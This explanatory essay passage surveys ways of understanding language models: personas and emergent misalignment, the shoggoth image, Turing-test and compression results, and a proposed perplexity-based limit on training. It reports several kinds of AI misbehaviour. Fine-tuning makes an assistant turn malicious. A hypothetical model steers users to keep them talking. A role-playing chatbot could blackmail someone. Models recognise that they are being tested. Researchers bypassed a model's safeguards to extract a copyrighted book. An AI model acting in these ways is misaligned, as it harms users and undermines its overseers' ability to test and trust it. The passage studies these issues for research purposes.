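*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes instead that the training damages the network's ability to keep characters apart, so that the Assistant blurs into the others. To test this, it suggests repeating the harmful training while forcing the model to keep answering questionnaires differently for different characters. If the Assistant still turned nasty, the collapse would not be necessary for that change.

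A third explanation, which *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) attributes to Soligo and colleagues, is that networks learn to be bad in general more easily than they learn to be bad only at code. This may be the persona explanation in other words, since the general solution could be easy because the network already has a villainous persona. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) takes that position. Part of its evidence is that after the relevant directions were removed, the misalignment did not come back, even on a second pass through the training data.

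Personas therefore seem to explain much of the behaviour. The main evidence is that researchers can produce and remove it by changing the personas. The experiments don't rule out other changes during the training.

### What the shoggoth image asserts

When a friendly assistant starts talking about enslaving humanity, people may feel that its mask has slipped. A popular drawing of language models, which people began sharing at the end of 2022, encourages this idea. It shows a shoggoth, a huge, shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories, wearing a small smiley-face mask. The monster represents the network, and the mask represents the assistant.

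The image combines two claims that people often accept or reject together. One is that the network is very unlike a human mind. The other, which Marks and colleagues call the shoggoth view, is that it has aims of its own, plays the Assistant only because this serves those aims, and could take off the mask. The first claim can easily be true without the second. The weather is nothing like a human mind either, and it isn't plotting. (Andrej Karpathy's later name for language models, "ghosts", keeps the strangeness but ties them to the people who wrote their text.)

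Shanahan and colleagues had rejected the second claim for base models. They argued that a user who tricks a chatbot into making threats has called up an unpleasant character, not the network's true voice, because the network has none. They also recognized that role play can still do harm. A chatbot that can send email could blackmail someone even if it is only playing a character.

For trained assistants, Marks and colleagues contrast the shoggoth with an "operating system" view, in which the network runs the Assistant as a computer runs a program, and the network itself has no goals. They also describe an intermediate possibility, the "router". For example, a model trained to keep users talking might learn to switch to another character whenever a user seems bored. No character would be trying to hold the user's attention, but the system as a whole would act as if it were.

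To look for a hidden agent behind the assistant character, researchers removed the conversation format. Given only the line "Please write me a poem about cats", Claude Opus 4.6 treated it as part of a computer file and produced several lines of formatting code. A base model might do the same, but a hidden agent with its own plans would have little reason to.

In another test, Marks and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 complete a message from a user who was flipping a coin to decide Claude's task. Heads meant an easy question about dice, and tails meant working out how to poison a city's water supply. When completing the user's sentence about how the coin landed, Claude gave "heads" a probability of 88% and "tails" 1%. Over 50 variants, it systematically favoured the outcome that led to the task it preferred, whereas its base model mostly stayed near 50%.

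This result is hard to reconcile with the idea of a neutral simulator, which would simulate a fair coin without regard to what Claude prefers. But the preference shown here, for harmless work over mass poisoning, is the Assistant's own. If something behind the Assistant character is influencing the output in this case, its preferences look a lot like the Assistant's.

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour its character explains, and whether more reinforcement learning will change this. They had not found that the character became a worse guide to behaviour during 2025, when the use of reinforcement learning grew substantially. By contrast, in April 2026 nostalgebraist offered some "subjective observations" that assistant personas seem increasingly incoherent.

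### Human answers, other methods

A system can imitate what people produce without imitating how they produce it. Three results from 2025 show how far apart these can be.

The first is a modern version of Turing's game. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Jones and Bergen had interrogators exchange typed messages with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes, then say which was the person. The interrogators chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 73% of the time, more often than they chose the real person.

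The 73% figure depended heavily on the instructions. Jones and Bergen always told the models to pass as human, but for that result they also described a character to play, a rather introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Without this description, interrogators took GPT-4.5 for the human only 36% of the time. They took Meta's Llama 3.1 for the human 56% of the time with the character and 38% without it. ELIZA, the therapist program from 1966, got 23%, slightly more than the 21% for GPT-4o without a character.

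GPT-4.5 had the same weights under both prompts, so the test measured the character at least as much as the network. The result is good evidence that one network can play many characters, and it supports Turing's remark that a good player needs human weaknesses. It provides almost no evidence about whether GPT-4.5 thinks as people do.

Psychologists have tried to model human thinking more closely with Centaur, a language model unrelated to Rao's chess centaurs. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), Binz and colleagues further trained a version of Llama 3.1 on written records of 160 psychology experiments, with more than 60,000 participants and 10 million choices. Centaur learned to predict what each participant would choose next.

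In nearly every experiment, Centaur predicted the choices of people who were not in its training data better than models psychologists had designed for the task. It also predicted choices well after some changes to the experiments, such as replacing the spaceships in a cover story with flying carpets. Binz and colleagues presented it as a step towards a unified theory of the mind.

Bowers and colleagues tested whether Centaur shares human limits. People can usually repeat a list of about seven digits, but Centaur could repeat 256. In a reaction-time test, they could get it to produce reaction times of one millisecond, far faster than nerves and muscles allow. Liu and Ding replaced the instructions for some tasks with an order to always give the same answer. Centaur still often predicted what the original participants had chosen, which suggests that it was relying partly on patterns in the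 records rather than on understanding the task.

These objections are serious if Centaur is treated as a theory of the mind, because a theory of memory ought to predict that people forget, but they matter much less if it is used only to make predictions. Binz and colleagues also looked for choices that Centaur predicted but a simple psychological model did not, and used them to improve the simple model. This can work even if Centaur arrives at its predictions in a way that no person does.

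The third result goes inside a model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found two processes running side by side:

1. One estimates the size of the answer. Something near 36 plus something near 60 is roughly 92.
2. The other deals only with the last digits. A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5.
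3. The network combines the two. The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95.

When researchers asked Claude how it had added two numbers, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. That method is correct, but the researchers had seen the network use a different one. In the terms of the persona selection model, Claude's answer described how the Assistant character adds, rather than how the network does. The model probably learned to explain sums separately from learning to do them. Its training text contains many explanations of carrying the 1, so it learned to explain sums that way, but it learned to calculate them with a procedure that schools don't teach.

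The tracing method works on a simplified copy of the network, so it may have missed part of the computation. Claude's explanation may be one of the more humanlike parts of how it adds, because people also give false accounts of their own reasoning. In well-known psychology experiments, people have confidently explained their choices with reasons that could not have been the real ones.

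## 2023–2026: Language models as compressed text

Claude adds 36 and 59 by a method that schools don't teach, and the method works on sums that Claude has not seen before. In February 2023 the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang cited arithmetic as evidence that language models lack methods of this kind. His *New Yorker* essay *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* describes ChatGPT as a compressed copy of other people's text with most of the detail missing. Six months later Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, also started from the idea of compression but reached almost the opposite conclusion.

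### A photocopier that changed the numbers

Compression means storing data in fewer bits. Lossless compression, as in a zip file, lets a program recover the original exactly. Lossy compression, as in a JPEG photograph, lets it recover only an approximation, but can make the file much smaller.

Chiang's main example is a Xerox photocopier at a German construction company. In 2013 the staff copied the plan of a house with three rooms, whose areas were 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres. On the copy, all three were 14.13. The machine compressed each scanned page before printing it by storing only one copy of patches that looked alike, and the three labels were similar enough to be stored as one. Blurred numbers would have made it obvious that the copy was bad, but these were sharp.

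Chiang then imagines someone about to lose internet access forever, with a server that has room for only 1% of the internet's text. A lossy program could keep the gist of most pages, though not their exact wording. He thinks ChatGPT is much like that server, and that the facts it makes up are like the room labels, because the program replaces lost detail with something that fits the surroundings.

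If this is right, a model should retain facts that its training text repeats and lose the rare ones. Kandpal and colleagues had found this pattern in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022). BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights, correctly answered about 25% of trivia questions with around ten relevant documents in its training text, and over 55% of those with around ten thousand. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI derived a minimum error rate for such facts. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

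But missing detail doesn't explain why a model answers when it could admit that it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers grade models, a cause with no counterpart in a photocopier. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model that guesses scores higher than one that admits ignorance.

Chiang's argument about arithmetic was weaker. He granted that the best way to compress a million worked sums would be to discover the rules of arithmetic and store a calculator program. GPT-3 evidently hadn't done so, because it got only about 10% of five-digit sums right. That was a fair conclusion about GPT-3, but later models add long numbers much more reliably.

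Chiang also suggested that if OpenAI wouldn't train its next model on ChatGPT's output, readers should take that as a sign that the output isn't good enough for them either. People could have more confidence in a model whose output was good enough to train new models on, he argued, though he suspected that building one would take a major breakthrough. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) found some support for his worry that copies of copies get blurrier. They trained each generation of a small language model on the output of the one before, and by the ninth generation a passage about medieval architecture had turned into a list of jackrabbits.

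The breakthrough seems to have come anyway. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek had its reasoning model R1 write about 600,000 worked solutions, which it combined with 200,000 other examples to train smaller models. The smaller models became much better at mathematics. DeepSeek had kept only solutions that reached the right answer, which probably explains why the text didn't degrade the way repeated photocopies do.

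### Why a good compressor has to find structure

Sutskever gave his argument in a talk at the Simons Institute in Berkeley, *An Observation on Generalization* (2023). He wanted to explain why predicting ordinary text should help with any other task. It goes roughly like this:

1. Take two collections of data, such as web pages and a set of exam questions with their answers.
2. Compress each one separately and add up the sizes.
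3. Now compress them together. A good compressor needs less space, because it can store whatever the two have in common once.
4. The space saved measures how much the web pages help with the exam.
5. The best possible compressor would use the shortest program that prints the data, so it would miss nothing that the two have in common.

Nobody can run the best possible compressor, just as nobody can run Solomonoff's ideal predictor. Sutskever suggested that training a large neural network amounts to a rough search for such a compressor. His argument is a reason to expect better compressors to be more useful.

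He had given a more vivid example that March, in a conversation with Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia. Suppose a model reads a detective novel up to the last page, where the detective gathers everyone and announces the name of the murderer. To predict the next word well, the model has to have followed the plot. (A model could also do fairly well by learning that it's rarely the most obvious suspect, which is a regularity of detective novels and has little to do with the evidence.)

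Chiang and Sutskever agree about what perfect compression would require. Chiang uses the example of a calculator to make the same point that Sutskever makes with the detective novel. However, they disagree about how close real models have come to it.

Weights & Biases, which sells tools for training models, reports that the OpenAI team behind GPT-4.5 treated pretraining as compression and cited Solomonoff's idea in support. The team also insisted on measuring progress by how well a model predicts new text rather than by its benchmark scores.

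### From probabilities to bits

The link between predicting and compressing is exact. If two tokens are equally likely, the receiver needs one bit to know which came next. Four equally likely tokens take two bits, and eight take three. In general, a token with probability *p* is like one of 1/*p* equally likely choices, so it takes log₂(1/*p*) bits, or −log₂ *p*. Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, calls this number the token's surprisal.

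Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.9 to the next three tokens of a text. Encoding those tokens takes 1, 2 and 0.15 bits, or about 3.15 bits in total. A program with no information about language and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would have to treat every token as equally likely, so each would take 15.6 bits and the three together 46.8.

It may seem impossible to send 0.15 of a bit. Arithmetic coding, a technique from the 1970s, gets around this by turning the whole text into a single number:

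1. Start with the range from 0 to 1 and divide it among all the possible first tokens, so that each gets a share equal to its probability. The actual token has probability 0.5 and gets, say, the range from 0.5 to 1.
2. Divide that range among the possible second tokens in the same way. The actual one gets a quarter of it, say from 0.625 to 0.75.
3. The third token gets nine tenths of what is left, say from 0.625 to 0.7375.
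4. Send enough binary digits to pick out a number in the final range. Here 1010 will do, because every binary fraction that begins 0.1010 lies between 0.625 and 0.6875.

The receiver has the same model, so it can divide the ranges the same way and read off the tokens one by one, like the identical twin in Shannon's guessing game. The width of the final range is the product of the three probabilities, 0.1125, and −log₂ 0.1125 is again 3.15 bits. The sender had to round this up to four bits, but rounding happens only once per message, however long the message is. Greene puts the waste at a couple of bits for a long text.

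Log loss is the average cost per token. For a text of *T* tokens, it is

L = −(1/T) Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Researchers usually take natural logarithms here, as Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, so the result is in units of about 1.44 bits. Perplexity is e^L, the number of equally likely tokens that would be just as hard to choose between. For the three tokens above, the log loss is 0.73 and the perplexity is 2.07. For the program that knows nothing, the perplexity is 50,000.

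Log loss is also the penalty that engineers reduce in pretraining, so they are literally training a compressor, whatever else the network turns out to be.

### Counting the model itself

The receiver also needs the model, so a fair comparison has to add the size of the model to the size of the message. Otherwise, anyone could win a compression contest by putting the whole text inside the decompression program and sending an empty message.

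In *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023), Delétang and colleagues used DeepMind's language model Chinchilla to compress one-gigabyte files. Chinchilla has 70 billion weights, which take up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. Anyone who had to send the model along with a compressed file would send about 140 times as much data as the original file.

The result is different for the training text. The largest version of Llama 3 has 405 billion weights, which take up 810 gigabytes. If a token averages about four bytes, its 15.6 trillion training tokens take up about 62,000 gigabytes, so the weights need 1.3% as much space as the text. That is close to the 1% Chiang chose for his imaginary server.

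The sender can even avoid sending the weights, as the researcher Jack Rae pointed out in a 2023 talk, *Compression for AGI*. The sender and receiver start with the same untrained network. Each time the receiver decodes a piece of text, both train their copies on it in exactly the same way, so the copies stay identical. The message is then as long as all the penalties during training added together, plus a short program that describes how to train. By this measure, the best compressor is the network that learns fastest, and a network's size doesn't count against it.

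### Pictures, sounds and benchmark scores

Delétang and colleagues also gave Chinchilla, which had been trained mostly on text, small pieces of greyscale photographs and recorded speech converted into characters. It compressed the photographs to 43.4% of their original size, compared with 58.5% for PNG, a format designed for images, and the speech to 16.4%, compared with 30.3% for the audio format FLAC.

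Some of what the network learned from text, such as detecting repeating patterns and predicting that they will continue, must therefore be general enough to work on a completely different kind of data. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the network is a store of blurred web pages. But predicting that a grey pixel will resemble its neighbours is much easier than understanding a picture, and it wouldn't help anyone tell which way a flag is blowing.

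*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models that compress text better are also better at other tasks. It measured how many bits each of about thirty open base models needed per character of recent web text, computer code and mathematical papers, and compared this with the models' average scores on twelve benchmarks of knowledge, coding and mathematics. Models that needed fewer bits scored higher, and the relationship was almost linear, with a correlation of around −0.95, even though the models came from different companies and differed in size.

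This is strong evidence that log loss tracks something useful in base models, but weaker evidence that compression is intelligence, since both measures improve when developers use more computing power and better text. Human performance is also a problem for the stronger view. Shlegeris and colleagues (2022) had people play a version of Shannon's game with tokens, and even one of the smallest versions of GPT-3 predicted the next token better than they did. If intelligence were only text compression, that model would have been smarter than those people, yet in 2022 people were still better than it at nearly everything else.

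### What the weights keep

A language model can compress any text losslessly if its weights are combined with a message that corrects every wrong prediction. The weights alone are a lossy store of the text the model trained on. These two claims are compatible, though people often quote one against the other. A chatbot's user has only the weights and a prompt. If the user asks it to recite a poem and the model is unsure of the third line, nothing corrects it, so it writes a likely line.

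Morris and colleagues, in *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?* (2025), measured how much a network's weights can store by training GPT-style networks on random strings. Random strings contain no pattern to learn, so a network can predict them better than chance only by storing them. As the researchers added more strings, the amount stored levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. When they used real text, the networks stored the details of particular passages until they were nearly full. After that they memorized less of each passage and relied more on general patterns, which seems to be when Sutskever's kind of compression begins in earnest.

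At 3.6 bits per weight, the largest Llama 3 model could store about 180 gigabytes, or one bit for every eleven tokens of its training text. This is an extrapolation, because Morris and colleagues measured much smaller networks. A model with that capacity can't contain a copy of most of its training text, but text that appears on thousands of web pages gets far more than an even share of the space.

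Cooper and colleagues showed how uneven memorization is in *Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models* (2025). They gave models 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that the model would continue with exactly the next 50. For 42% of the first Harry Potter book, a version of Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights gave a probability of more than half, which requires an average probability of about 98.6% per token. Encoding those 50 tokens with the model takes less than one bit, so practically all the information is already in the weights. For *Sandman Slim*, a less famous novel by Richard Kadrey, the share was 0.13%.

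Commercial chatbots can be made to do this too. In January 2026, Ahmed and colleagues reported that they had extracted 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book, almost word for word, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet after bypassing its safeguards. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced 76.8% without a bypass. GPT-4.1 soon refused to continue, and they recovered only 4%.

### Two courts on stored copies

Whether a model "contains" a book matters in copyright law. In November 2025, two courts gave different answers within a week.

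In London, the picture agency Getty Images had sued Stability AI over its image generator, Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its claim about the training during the trial because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. It still claimed that Stability had brought an "infringing copy" into the country by making the finished model available there. On 4 November the High Court rejected that claim. The judge, Joanna Smith, accepted that a copy needn't be a physical object. But she held that a model that has never stored Getty's photographs can't be a copy of them, even if its makers copied photographs to train it.

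GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs. ChatGPT produced them largely word for word when someone simply asked. OpenAI argued that its models don't store particular texts, only what they learned from the training data as a whole. On 11 November the Munich Regional Court decided that the lyrics were fixed in the weights and that this was a reproduction under German law, even though they were there only as probabilities, because a user could get them back out. The court also decided that the exception for data mining didn't apply. The exception allows copying in order to analyse a text, and the court thought memorizing the text went further than that.

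The rulings are less opposed than they look. Getty hadn't argued that the weights contained its photographs, so the London court never had to weigh evidence of extraction. Some evidence does exist. In 2023 Carlini and colleagues recovered about a hundred training images from Stable Diffusion, after trying the captions of 350,000 that appeared often in its training data. The Munich court considered nine songs and could read the output. On the evidence from books, a general ruling either way would be a mistake, because Llama 3.1 contains a good part of Harry Potter, in any sense that matters to a publisher, and next to nothing of *Sandman Slim*.

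### Pachocki's proposal

While the courts focused on what a model stores, Jakub Pachocki, who succeeded Sutskever as OpenAI's chief scientist, focuses on what compression enables a model to do. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay of 22 November 2026, Pachocki (2026) describes the many techniques in modern AI as mostly ways of "harnessing" intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a compressor on a huge amount of data. He argues that new and surprising abilities arise mainly from progress in compression, so developers should track perplexity.

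He backed this up by publishing figures that companies normally keep secret. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, explain that they cover 13 base models, all tested on the same computer code from OpenAI's own codebase, which the company had kept out of training. The numbers are log-perplexities, another name for log loss. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main ones:

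| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What Pachocki links it to |
|---|---|---|
| about 0.99 | 2.69 | GPT-3.5 |
| about 0.91 | 2.48 | GPT-4 |
| about 0.76 | 2.14 | the first groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | further "transformative capabilities", not yet known |

The perplexities follow from the formula above. For example, e^0.76 is 2.14, so at that level the model is on average slightly more uncertain than if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

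Going from 2.69 to 2.14 could take a model from GPT-3.5's school essays to new mathematics if much of the improvement is on the few tokens that are hardest to predict. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program has 1,000 tokens, and 990 of them are brackets, repeated names and other easy material that takes one bit each. Predicting the other ten requires understanding what the program does. A weak model gives each of these a probability of about one in a thousand, which takes ten bits, while a strong model gives each a probability of one half, which takes one. The average falls only from 1.09 bits to 1.00, though the strong model gets half of the hard tokens right and the weak one gets almost none.

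The same example shows why nobody can infer a model's abilities from the curve. The average falls by the same amount whichever ten tokens the model has learned to predict. Pachocki admits that he doesn't know which abilities will appear between 0.68 and 0.70. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky as remarking that nobody on Earth had predicted which ability would appear at which point on the scale. So perplexity can indicate that new abilities are coming, but testers still have to find out what they are.

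That warning may be needed soon. Cotra and Denain found that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. OpenAI has an unreleased model at 0.732. At the recent pace, the company would reach 0.70 within about three months, but that pace is estimated from few models over less than a year.

Pachocki expects that at this level, developers will find it harder to check what their models are doing, and models will more often recognise when someone is testing them. He therefore wants companies to agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements. No company would cross a limit until researchers had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as finding a replacement for monitors that read a model's written reasoning. A week later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman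 of OpenAI suggested perplexity as the measure for their own proposal.

### Different tokens, different scores

Companies split text into tokens differently, so two models that compress text equally well can have different perplexities per token. Suppose two models each need four bits to encode the word "unhappily". One treats it as a single token, which gives four bits per token and a perplexity of 16. The other splits it into two tokens, which gives an average of two bits per token and a perplexity of 4.

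Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, pointed out within hours of Pachocki's essay that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Their perplexity per token is therefore lower, and a simple limit on it would restrict them first. Researchers at OpenAI replied that this is easy to correct. They are right about the arithmetic, because dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens removes the problem, as Huang and colleagues did. The companies would still have to agree on a test text that none of them had trained on.

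There are also doubts about OpenAI's own curve. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that it may not correct for GPT-4o's change in how OpenAI splits text into tokens. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is partly an artefact, since newer models train on more code and the test consists of code. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the acceleration, but notes that OpenAI admits it had little test data.

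### Kaplan's reply

On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published his company's figures in return. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool and says he is eager to work on shared measures. But he thinks loss would make a poor limit on its own for three reasons, one of which is that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning.

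His best evidence comes from models with nearly the same loss but very different abilities. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 gives the fullest account of the numbers in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The capability score below is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
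| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Anthropic's internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Faisal (2026) notes in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that Anthropic and OpenAI each measured loss on their own data and in their own units. Readers can therefore compare the shapes of the curves but not their values, even though Claude's losses look far lower than OpenAI's.

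Among OpenAI's models, o3 scores 22 points above GPT-4o with practically the same loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 is stronger evidence against Pachocki's proposal, because it compressed text better than o3 but scored 12 points lower. A limit on loss set between the two would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the stronger model. Kaplan concludes that a low loss tends to guarantee a certain level of ability, but a higher loss doesn't rule out greater ability.

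This is a serious objection to perplexity as a speed limit, but a weaker one to the claim that most of the intelligence comes from compression, because the best models in the table also have the lowest losses. Anthropic's figures also suggest that compression depends heavily on how developers train their models. According to 机器之心, most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, well below what outsiders had assumed, and Kaplan credits better algorithms for much of the progress. Like the AlphaGo Zero results, this is evidence against Rao's idea of a model as a camera.

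Kaplan's other objections are about how companies would behave under a limit. They could make their loss look worse while giving up almost nothing, for instance by changing how training winds down, because customers don't buy a model for its loss. In an extreme case, a model that gives the letter Z a probability of zero has infinite perplexity on any text containing a Z, but could be brilliant at everything else. Faking a low score on a broad set of benchmarks is harder, because the company would have to make its product worse or lie about it.

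A limit on pretraining might also push companies towards smaller base models with much heavier reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier. He compared four Claude models with similar later training. In automated tests for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, the smallest scored 3.19 and the largest 2.67. He calls this result preliminary, and it should be read cautiously because the largest model also showed the most signs of detecting that it was being tested.

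Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much progress would continue if perplexity reached a limit, using 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov adjusted their perplexities for differences in tokens and fitted a line that predicts a model's capability score from its perplexity and release date. Among models with the same perplexity, the score rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. So about half of the improvement (52%, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%) came from something other than better compression. Testing on web text instead of code made little difference, which also somewhat weakens Ord's worry.

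Raschka's interpretation of that other half, which would fit Pachocki's view, is that later training and the harness help a model use the knowledge it gained in pretraining. If so, the models in Ivanov's sample were getting better at using what they had already compressed, and the gains at a fixed perplexity should eventually stop, though eighteen months of data is too little to tell.

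## 2025–2026: Language models as cultural and social technology

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) groups language models with older systems that let people use what others know, such as writing, print, markets, bureaucracies and elections. It extends Chiang's JPEG comparison to these systems. A market price, for example, is also a lossy summary. It reflects the wheat harvest, the baker's rent and the cost of diesel, so someone buying bread can ignore all of them, but nobody can work out the harvest from the price.

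In their paper, a political scientist, a psychologist, a statistician and a sociologist called the usual debate about whether models are intelligent agents "fundamentally misconceived". An agent, in their sense, perceives a changing world and acts on it, builds and revises its own picture of that world, and sets itself new goals. They thought language models were fundamentally different from agents and that making the models larger wouldn't change that. Two of them later called the mistake a category error, meaning that it puts language models in the wrong class of thing.

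In the blog post *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions*, the statistician Cosma Shalizi (2025) compares language models to library card catalogues, which also put readers in touch with other people's work. He thinks worrying about models growing into uncontrollable superintelligences makes about as much sense as having nightmares about the catalogues going feral.

Shalizi explains the source of a model's ability with a distinction from the historian Jacques Barzun. Intelligence belongs to one person and dies with them, while "intellect" is intelligence that people have stored and shared. For example, millions of people use the alphabet who could never have invented it. On this view, models supply intellect, as schools do, and much of what looks like a clever person's own intelligence is also intellect.

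### Two earlier versions of the idea

The literary scholar Underwood had proposed something similar in October 2021 in *Mapping the latent spaces of culture*, a reply to "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots". Bender and colleagues had argued in that paper that no communicative intent lies behind a model's text. Underwood answered that historians regularly find meaning in nursery rhymes and folktales, which no single author planned. He thought people should treat language models as models of culture rather than as failed copies of one person's understanding.

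His best example comes from early image generators. Users found that adding "Unreal Engine" to a request produced pictures in a consistent, cartoonish style. Unreal Engine is software for making video games, and its name appears in the captions of many pictures on the web. The phrase worked because of how people label pictures, not because of the dictionary meaning of "unreal".

Underwood compared AI to movable type, and added that its consequences included centuries of religious war. So the comparison with older technologies isn't meant to make AI sound harmless or dull. In *A more interesting upside of AI* (2025), he noted that AI enthusiasts tend to be disappointed when told "this is like writing". He thinks they shouldn't be, since it is hard to imagine science without writing.

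Alison Gopnik, the psychologist among the four, studies how children learn. She had made her case in popular articles in 2022, and Shalizi calls the view "Gopnikism". It rests on a distinction between passing on what people believe and finding out whether it is true. Children will copy every step of a demonstration, including steps that do nothing, but they also experiment to see what happens. A culture needs both, because without discovery there would be nothing worth copying. Gopnik thinks language models are extremely good at copying but have no way to make discoveries.

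### A teapot instead of a compass

Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023), in *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, tested this with everyday objects. In one problem, participants had to draw a circle without a compass, using a ruler, a teapot or a stove. The teapot works because they can trace its round base. The ruler doesn't help, although people associate rulers with compasses. In a separate task, participants only had to say which object goes best with a compass, and the right answer was the ruler.

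The participants were 30 adults and 42 children aged three to seven. The models got the problems as text, with the three options in all six possible orders, because the order affected their answers.

| | Which object goes with the tool? | Which object could do its job? |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 84.9% | 95.7% |
| Children | 88.4% | 85.2% |
| GPT-4 | 83.3% | 75.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 73.1% | 58.9% |
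| Claude | 69.9% | 58.2% |
| FLAN-T5 | 74.8% | 45.7% |
| text-davinci-003 | 59.9% | 8.9% |

The oldest OpenAI model in the test, text-davinci-003, scored far below the 33% expected from guessing at finding new uses, so something was steering it away from the right answer, most likely the association between the ruler and the compass. That fits Gopnik's prediction very well, but GPT-4's score fits it much less well. Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado (2025), in *Reasoning about Affordances*, point out that GPT-4 was 9.3 points behind the children and the children were 10.5 points behind the adults, yet nobody concludes from that gap that children can't find new uses for things.

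Gjerde and colleagues then wrote twenty new problems, whose answers models couldn't have read, and added a second tempting object to each. When GPT-4o had to name its choice immediately, it scored at least 12 points below people. When the researchers asked it to assess each object before choosing, it scored 85%, less than one point below people. Yiu and colleagues hadn't tried this, so they may have underestimated GPT-4.

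When asked how to carry water without a glass, GPT-3.5 usually rejected a swimming cap, once because swimming caps keep water out. GPT-4o correctly treated an upturned cap as a container and chose it every time. But both models did very badly when asked how to cut a cucumber into cubes without a knife. The correct answer was a ruler, which 80% of people chose, while the models tended to choose a vegetable peeler. Gjerde and colleagues suggest that it may be hard to know a ruler can cut a cucumber without having handled such things. This is plausible, though the cucumber was only one question out of twenty. In a second experiment with nine objects to choose from, people still scored higher than GPT-4o, by 79% to 71%.

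Yiu and colleagues had said in advance that if a model trained only on text mastered a skill, they would conclude that people can acquire that skill by imitation. This rule is sensible for studying children, but it makes the general theory hard to refute, because any skill that models acquire stops counting as innovation. The more specific suggestion, that learning from text might not be enough to find new uses for objects, now looks mostly wrong.

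Their other experiment used a machine that lights up when someone puts the right blocks on it, sometimes only in the right combination. Four-year-olds worked out the rule by trying blocks. Language models read a description of the children's trials and failed to find the rule, and some of them cited the researchers' published articles as the source of their answers. The comparison wasn't quite equal, since the children chose their own trials. A fairer test would let the model choose its trials too, as current systems with tools can.

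### What a summary leaves out

Farrell and Shalizi (2026) examine how language models affect societies in *AI as Social Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "coarse-graining" to mean any picture of something complex that keeps a few features and drops the rest. Macaques, for example, exchange signals of submission, which give the troop a rough picture of who would beat whom without having to remember every fight. Large human societies need many coarse-grainings, such as prices, census categories and inflation figures, because nobody can keep track of millions of people individually.

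Every coarse-graining loses information, and the loss often hurts some people more than others. In nineteenth-century Chicago, dealers sorted grain into a few grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect each load. The owners of the grain elevators could then mix good grain with poor until the mixture only just qualified for the better grade, and keep the difference in price. Farmers felt cheated but found it hard to say how, because the rules looked purely technical. Farrell and Shalizi expect people harmed by AI to find it even harder to explain what went wrong, since even engineers often can't say what categories a network is using.

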